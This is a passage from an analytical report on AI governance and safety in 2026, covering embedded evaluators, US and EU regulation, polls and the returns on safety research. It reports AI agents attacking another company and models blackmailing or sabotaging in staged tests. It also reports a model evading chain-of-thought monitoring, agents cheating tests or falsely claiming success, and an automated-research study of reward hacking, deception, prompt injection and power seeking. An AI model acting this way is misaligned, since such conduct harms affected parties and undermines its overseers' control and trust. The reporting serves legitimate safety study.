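During these months the public depended on the companies' own accounts, a weakness that embedded evaluators address. An evaluator with an employee's access can see a model during training and ask staff what worries them. How much this helps depends on the terms. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and other specialists set out the terms they consider necessary in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said evaluators should have full control over what they write, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends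 on what they find. They also said evaluators should be open about what they were and were not allowed to see.

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, the same day. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That is at least $200 million a year each on average, and $200 million is roughly a tenth of what all the donors on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026. But the two companies had already partnered in December 2025 to sell AI services to businesses, which seems to conflict with the forum's rule about other business.

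The companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their main findings without such control. Three days later, Anthropic had apparently softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports and said it removed only confidential information. The companies have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, because details that help readers judge a model's danger may also help rivals copy the model.

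Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic appears to have kept at least the first stage of its pledge. The access has helped METR more than the public, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence from METR's published report on its research.

OpenAI took until 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, to publish *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

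- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
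- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI granted narrower access than the employee-like access Altman had described. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards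 for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The rule about approved employees matters because OpenAI dismissed three people in October for, in its words, breaking rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an employee who has read about the dismissals and can only raise a concern with OpenAI's knowledge may well keep it to themselves.

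Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. However, Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes. If OpenAI removes evidence or refuses to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can tell readers and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI would have had little reason to agree to these terms if it wanted only good publicity.

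### Quick to react, slow to prevent

AI developers did better in 2026 than the more pessimistic models and games would suggest. Unlike the teams in *Intelligence Rising*, OpenAI held back a finished model over a safety concern, even though it had a close rival and no law required it to. It also acted more cautiously than Boeing and its regulators did after the first 737 MAX crash. Within weeks of learning that its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI stopped profitable work and accepted a lasting cost for monitoring.

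The case against the companies is that they could have avoided most of this. OpenAI's agents had misused a shared service in May, and monitoring more of the training runs required no new science. Anthropic's tests were badly configured as early as April. OpenAI restarted its largest run less than six weeks after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and had to stop it again within a month.

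These two accounts are compatible, since a company can react quickly and still be bad at prevention. Fast repairs are enough as long as people can undo each failure. Preventing an irreversible failure depends on how a developer treats earlier signs like those in May.

It is also unclear how much of the response was due to the incidents. OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face breach and because Astra might have become capable of dangerous hacking. The second reason might have been enough on its own. Lawsuits, pressure from politicians and customers' worries also came in the same few months. OpenAI had restricted an internal model before anyone outside the company was hurt, so some of its caution evidently did not depend on public alarm.

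A developer with equally capable systems, the same rivals and no incident would help separate these causes. Meta comes closest among the companies discussed here, and it also delayed a model. OpenAI's troubles may have frightened the whole industry, or any company with a powerful enough model may find reasons to wait. The dates fit either explanation. The length of the delays is also uncertain, because the companies did not publish release schedules beforehand.

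The most informative decisions are those a company makes when only its own staff know about a problem. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was close to this, and it counts in the company's favour. But a model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, because a business that asks an agent to tidy its accounts does not want it to start moving money. A harder test would be whether a company would shelve a model that customers loved and that did everything they asked, but behaved differently when there were signs that nobody was monitoring it.

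## What governments and the public did

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models in October 2026 after deciding on its own that this was safe. No American law required it to ask anyone first, although governments had by then spent three years founding institutes, signing declarations and passing laws on AI.

Between 2023 and 2026, governments made many announcements about AI but imposed only a few binding duties on frontier developers. A government can announce a policy with little effort and drop it later. A binding duty forces a company to test, monitor or report, but it changes little unless someone checks compliance and penalises violations.

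### An order and two institutes

Barnett took the US executive order of October 2023 as a sign that society was paying attention. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to tell the government how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. But the order set no standard for a model to pass and gave nobody the power to stop a release. Congress had never written the reporting duty into law, so President Trump was able to end it by revoking the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Joe Biden signed it.

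Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes in late 2023. Both depended on companies to share their models voluntarily. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The American institute has since changed its name again, to CAISSI, because the White House prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that the institute hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later. In August members of Congress began asking why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. More recently, according to two former officials, the White House asked the institute's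 staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or bury the findings, while others hope the connection will bring the institute more influence and money. The institute cannot order a company to do anything and has influence mainly through what it publishes, so the end of its public reports is a loss.

Britain's institute still tests frontier models, but it needs American companies to cooperate. The US government had asked developers not to show the institute unreleased models but withdrew the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

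### Washington's voluntary system

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. The Trump administration then argued for weeks about whether to review such models before release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the compromise that Trump signed on 2 June. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before they show it to other partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a secret test of hacking ability. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) notes that the order rules out compulsory licensing.

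In practice the system was less voluntary than the order suggests. The Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, 2026). In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the administration approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, ChinaTechNews' copy of the CNBC report). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

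The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)), and it was still secret in mid-October. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model must do to pass. The export controls show that a government can restrict a model almost at once when it sees a specific threat, much faster than any legislature could act. That threat was hacking, however, and a model that was mediocre at hacking but concealed its aims might never qualify for review.

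On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord states no penalty for breaking it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim to hold the first board committee meetings by 31 January 2027.

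Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In October the task force declared that developers must report security incidents. The United States and China agreed in September to open a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agent for an attack, but it does not commit either country to any testing or slowdown.

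### The binding laws

Binding rules for frontier developers came from the European Union and from American states.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest rules for models presumed to carry "systemic risk", those trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, including by attacking it; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
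| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

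The European law is the strongest as written. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of that company's revenue. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the European law.

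European legislators also postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will start in August 2028 instead of August 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay is bad for job applicants rejected by faulty software, but it matters less for the risk of catastrophe because legislators did not postpone the rules for frontier models.

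SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework and then holds the company to it. This approach, called "trust but verify" (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*), has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. It is meant partly to gather evidence for better rules later. Its weakness is that a company with a vague framework has little to comply with.

The law's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. As passed in 2025, it covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. If agents break into another company and hurt nobody, the incident counts only if it meets another criterion, such as the agents deceiving their developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it a month after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).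 By October, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

### Investigations and lawsuits

In September, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments that covered loss of control, as the company had committed to do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This was one of the first public allegations under the law, SB 53. The law should catch this kind of breach because it lets the state enforce a company's published promises.

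California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November, less than four months after the company admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), legal grounds much older than any AI law. Bonta's office argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

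Florida's attorney general, a Republican, asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it (Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. An injunction in Florida could immediately impose oversight that Congress has debated for years. But lawsuits come after an incident, and although this one was mild, a lawsuit after a catastrophe might be too late.

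### How long a law takes

The next table shows the time from a rule's first formal proposal to when it takes effect. The last column shows how much AI time horizons would grow in that period if they doubled every seven months, the slower of METR's two rates.

| Rule | Proposed | In effect | Months | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, with enforcement | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | About 500-fold |
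| EU duties for high-risk uses, earliest date | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | About 2,500-fold |
| California, counting from an earlier bill that the governor vetoed | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | 10-fold |
| New York | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 9-fold |

American states legislated almost three times as fast as the European Union, though their laws required less. The EU's slower pace is less bleak than it looks because legislators could update the bill along the way. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them later. A law can also stay useful as the technology changes if it requires companies to look for serious risks rather than run one particular test.

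Congress has been slower than either. Eleven AI bills passed House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the incidents, the proposals became much tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under consideration in December. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI, the American institute, limit how fast a developer's models improve.

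Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately. Over those 18 months, time horizons would grow about sixfold if they doubled every seven months, and 32-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months, the latest rate.

The bill also has to pass. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed an AI law, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety has only a few dozen members.

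### Barnett's forecast so far

Barnett thought the United States would probably adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. No American rule clearly met that description by December 2026.

SB 53 comes closest. It requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight, and to report some cases in which a model deceives them. But they only have to report deception that someone has noticed, and the law doesn't require them to run any particular test to find it. It is also debatable whether a state law would satisfy Barnett's wording.

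The White House accord is closer in substance to meeting Barnett's test. The companies agreed to controls that "monitor the alignment of models", checked by an outside auditor. Those controls could reasonably include the lie detectors and hidden-motive searches that Barnett imagined. The accord still fails his test because it is voluntary and its controls concentrate on models that enter computer systems they should not. The June executive order is further from meeting the test, since it deals with hacking ability and is not binding.

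The United States has no rule that requires a company to test its models for hidden aims, sets a standard for how thorough the tests must be, and has someone outside the company check. The SAFE AI Act could provide such a rule if its regulator chose to include these tests in the safety standards. Europe already has something similar in its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories are expected to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by doing badly on purpose. American companies that sell in Europe may therefore develop such tests before any American law requires them.

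Barnett's forecast looks more likely to come true than it did in early 2025, when the federal government was revoking its only AI rule. He was right that attention would return as AI grew more powerful. But his deadline is eight years away. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, they will grow about 15,000-fold by then, so a law adopted in 2034 would fulfill his forecast but might be of no use.

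### What voters want

Americans of both parties favour AI regulation. In an October 2026 survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), 61% of Georgia Republicans chose more government regulation over letting companies regulate themselves. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports 74% support for regulation by a bipartisan agency.

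Pollsters have also asked how fast AI is developing and how dangerous it is. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the results of an AP-NORC poll, and CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports those of a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives the exit-poll figure.

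| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | Question, as reported | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, early October | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October | Registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |
| Navigator, October | Americans | More or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
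| University of Georgia, 7–15 October | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, by telephone | Should the government do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 70% yes |
| Exit poll, 3 November | Voters in the midterm elections | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote? | 56% "crucial or major factor" |

As reported, none of these questions included any tradeoffs. Someone who said they wanted more regulation might want less if it meant slower growth or a worse chatbot.

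The incidents of 2026 seem to have changed public opinion less than one might expect. The share of people who thought AI could get out of control, 62%, was about the same as in August 2025, before the first break-ins by AI agents. In Navigator's surveys, support for more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about four points, so the rise is probably real. The incidents could have caused it, but Americans were also arguing about jobs and data centres during that period.

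Americans also increasingly want the president and Congress to deal with AI, according to Navigator, though they still put inflation and the economy first. The exit poll suggests that AI influenced many votes in November, but the question covered AI and data centres together, so voters angry about noise and electricity bills could have given the same answer as voters afraid of extinction. In the same elections, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

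### Why popular rules can stall

A politician gains little from supporting a popular policy if few people base their vote on it. In a hypothetical state with a million voters, divided as in Navigator's survey, 660,000 would want more regulation and 120,000 would want less. Suppose that 2% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, and 8% of the opponents, because many of them work in the industry. A senator who backed a strict law would gain 13,200 votes and lose 9,600. If AI companies then paid for advertisements that turned another 5,000 voters against her, she would lose 1,400 votes overall by supporting a law that most voters want.

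If 5% of the supporters cared enough to change their vote, she would gain 33,000 votes and could easily withstand the advertisements, even though the majority is the same size in both cases. Persuading people to give AI a higher priority can therefore improve a law's chances more than increasing general support.

Voters' concern about AI may also lead to laws that do not address catastrophic risk. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, but nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Congress could respond with a law on jobs or data centres and leave frontier models unregulated. Voters would see the benefits of either law sooner than the benefits of preventing a catastrophe, and they also tend not to reward politicians for preventing damage from natural disasters.

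### The case against strict rules

Trump argues that if the government limits American developers, they will fall behind their Chinese competitors. The strongest version of this argument is also about safety. Rules that bind only American companies would slow the developers that American inspectors can reach and shrink the lead that gives those companies time to be careful. In Armstrong's model of a race, a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions. The argument is weaker if China is willing to negotiate, and the September dialogue is a small sign that it may be. The administration has also not always put the American lead first. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped.

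The economic cost of restraint could be large. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state therefore has good reason to avoid driving the companies away. It sued OpenAI anyway, which suggests that financial interests do not always stop a government from acting against AI companies.

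Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think detailed rules would be premature. AI changes so quickly that an early law may lock in the wrong precautions. A law written in 2023 might have required tests of what chatbots say, and companies could have passed every one of them while their agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Ziosi calls this a dilemma, because waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. Laws that mainly require companies to disclose what they find are sensible while the danger is unclear, but inadequate if the evidence arrives and nobody has the power to act on it.

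Governments may also abuse the power to approve models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use a role in choosing who gets early access to punish companies that quarrel with the administration (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a risk to national security after the company tried to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. One court permanently blocked part of that action and another upheld a separate part. However, the government took that action without a licensing law. Published criteria and a right of appeal might protect companies better than the current unpublished system.

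Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, opposed a coordinated slowdown for a different reason. He said that laboratories that cannot experiment safely should shut down, and that developers are already liable for the damage their models do. California's lawsuit will test whether existing law does make developers liable.

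## Whether more safety effort lowers the risk

Laws and lawsuits can make developers do more safety work, but that lowers the risk only if the work makes AI systems safer. Jones had to assume how effective safety spending is at reducing risk. A simple model shows what to expect from extra effort when people don't know how hard a problem is.

### Returns on a problem of unknown difficulty

The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Each problem has a difficulty D, measured in total effort. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. If D is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y, a total effort of z succeeds with probability

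P(success) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that making advanced AI safe will take between $1 billion and $1 trillion.

| Total effort | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 0% |
| $3 billion | 16% |
| $10 billion | 33% |
| $30 billion | 49% |
| $100 billion | 67% |
| $300 billion | 83% |
| $1 trillion | 100% |

Within this range, tripling the effort always adds about 16 percentage points (ln 3 / ln 1000), but each additional billion dollars adds less than the one before. The second billion adds 10 points, and the hundred-and-first adds about 0.14.

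Tripling a yearly budget does not triple total effort, which includes everything people have ever spent on the problem. If the world had spent $2 billion so far (an invented figure), donors giving at their expected 2026 rate would need a little over two years to triple the total. A 16-point gain in the chance of success would lower the risk by 8 points, not 16, if failure led to catastrophe half the time.

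Tripling the effort adds nothing if the problem is so easy that $1 billion has already solved it, or so hard that $1 trillion would not. Someone who sees a 50% chance that the difficulty lies outside this range should expect a gain of 8 percentage points from tripling, not 16. The range may also be too narrow. Cotton-Barratt suggests that someone who has no idea how hard the problem is should put no more than about 30% on any tenfold range, but splitting $1 billion to $1 trillion into three equally likely tenfold ranges puts 33% on each. Extending the top to $10 trillion would bring each below that limit and lower the gain from tripling to 12 points.

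In this model, failure shows something about how hard the problem is. If people had spent $10 billion without success, they could rule out the easiest third of the range, and the next tripling would add 24 points. But they would have to be able to recognise success. That is easier with a fusion reactor, which either delivers cheap power or does not, than with an AI system, which may pass every safety test and still have a fault that the tests miss.

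AI safety consists of many problems, and Cotton-Barratt extended the model to whole fields of research. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, assumes by default that returns to its grants are logarithmic, as they are in this model. For GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, it has used a curve on which returns diminish more slowly, so that tripling the money roughly doubles the benefit. Neither curve comes from data on AI safety.

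### What alignment training has achieved

Recent experiments show that training can greatly reduce some known kinds of misbehaviour. In 2025 Anthropic found that AI models, including its own, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, based on how often the model misbehaved in three staged dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

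| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that give ethical reasons | 3% |
| About three times as much of that data | 1% |
| Good advice to people who face dilemmas of their own, with 1/28 as much data | About 1% |

The content of the training data mattered far more than the amount. A developer that only bought more of the first kind might have concluded that the problem was expensive to fix.

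The result from the advice data is also the most encouraging, because the conversations look so little like the test. Training on near copies of the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but not on a separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the staged dilemmas, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training on near copies can therefore leave a developer worse informed, because it reduces misbehaviour on the test without fixing most of the underlying problem.

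Fixing one failure also does not prevent others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes four more kinds of failure, such as helping a company founder conceal financial misconduct, in simulations with newer models from six developers. The researchers searched for failures, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often it would in ordinary use.

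Good results are hard to interpret too, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any consistent difference between tests and real use is enough to cause this problem. A model may behave well in tests because it has accidentally overfit to them or because doing so serves its own goals, and its test behaviour cannot show which.

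### When a better model is harder to monitor

Progress in capability can weaken developers' existing safety tools. One of the most useful is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. It also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, and that Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so.

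Astra may well be safer than its predecessor today, since it misbehaves less. But its developer now depends more on alignment training having worked, because monitoring is less likely to catch a failure. OpenAI itself concluded that developers need ways to check a model besides reading its reasoning.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts who worried more about the precedent of using looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of a model repeatedly. This lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The experts feared that competitors would take the design further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

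Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that safety effort accumulates, so that $10 billion of work brings people $10 billion closer to a solution. It leaves out the possibility that a new AI design makes an old safety method less effective, in which case developers have to pay for part of that work again.

### Why money may not replace time

Extra money lets more people work at once, but some steps have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a project would take one team 24 months, including 6 months of experiments that each depend on the one before. With n equally good teams, it takes

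6 + 18/n months

Ten teams would need 7.8 months and a hundred would need 6.2. No budget could bring the time below six months. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would more than triple in those six months.

Researchers must also wait for some failures to appear. Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour in its Claude 4 models used chats in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough while people mainly chatted with models, but left a gap once models began to act as agents. Ten times as much chat data would probably not have revealed the gap. Researchers can study faults in advance by deliberately building them into weaker models, but they have to guess which faults will matter.

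A slowdown therefore gives researchers time for work that must be done one step at a time, while a bigger budget lets them do more of the other work. A delay that nobody uses for safety work does little more than postpone the danger.

### Letting AI do the research

AI agents could speed up safety research, especially where experiments are quick and easy to score. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether AI models, which already help build their own successors, could also help alignment researchers. Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) partly answered this question.

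Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. It could also see what the other four had found.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

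A model that starts out honest 40% of the time and ends up honest 85% of the time has closed 75% of the gap to full honesty. For each fault, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five such figures, so a method scored zero overall if even one measure did not improve.

| Fault | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Meets the measured target instead of the user's real aim | 96% |
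| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Gives harmful help when someone disguises the request | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people of different groups | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
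| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and received 30, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the people closed 20%. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison therefore shows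 that agents can search cheaply, but it does not show that they have better ideas. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn for eight hours.

As a side effect, the fixes made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check for lost ability did not flag these drops because it could only detect larger ones. A company might hesitate to sell a model that follows instructions less well.

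In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is promising because people may one day need weaker systems to help align stronger ones. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

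Chen and colleagues warn that the method may slow down as faults get harder to observe. Thirty rounds of half-hour training fit easily into two days, but if each round needed three days of agent work before the fault appeared, all thirty would take three months. More computers could run the trials at once, but then no trial could build on another's results. Capability research often has quicker feedback, so AI labour might speed it up more than it speeds up safety research.

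AI labour also affects when a pause is most valuable. If agents tripled the output of safety researchers, a three-month pause would yield nine months of work at today's rate. A developer therefore has a reason to save part of its lead time until its agents are useful. But if it waits too long, its agents may become too capable to control, or a competitor may catch up.

### Whether people can trust the results

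People can only use AI-made safety research if they can tell when it is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures in which, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Such errors are fairly easy to catch now. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

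Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, worry more about honest errors. They distinguish tasks with a clear right answer, such as proving a theorem, from tasks where human judgment is unreliable, such as deciding how far good test results show that a new system is safe to release. If people train agents by rewarding research that looks right, the surviving mistakes will be the ones people are worst at noticing.

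Errors may also be harder to spot because different checks share them. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if copies of one model designed all three, and there is a 5% chance that they share a blind spot for that system, all three miss it at least 5% of the time, which is at least fifty times as often. A company that assumed the checks were independent would greatly underestimate the risk, even though its 10% figure for each check was correct.

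Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers might discover an error only after someone has released a dangerous system. Physicists had more opportunity to correct their once widespread belief in an invisible substance that carried light, which experiments eventually disproved. The paper suggests breaking difficult judgments into smaller ones that people can check, or training agents on checkable tasks and working out when the skill carries over to other tasks, but neither approach is ready for use in alignment research.

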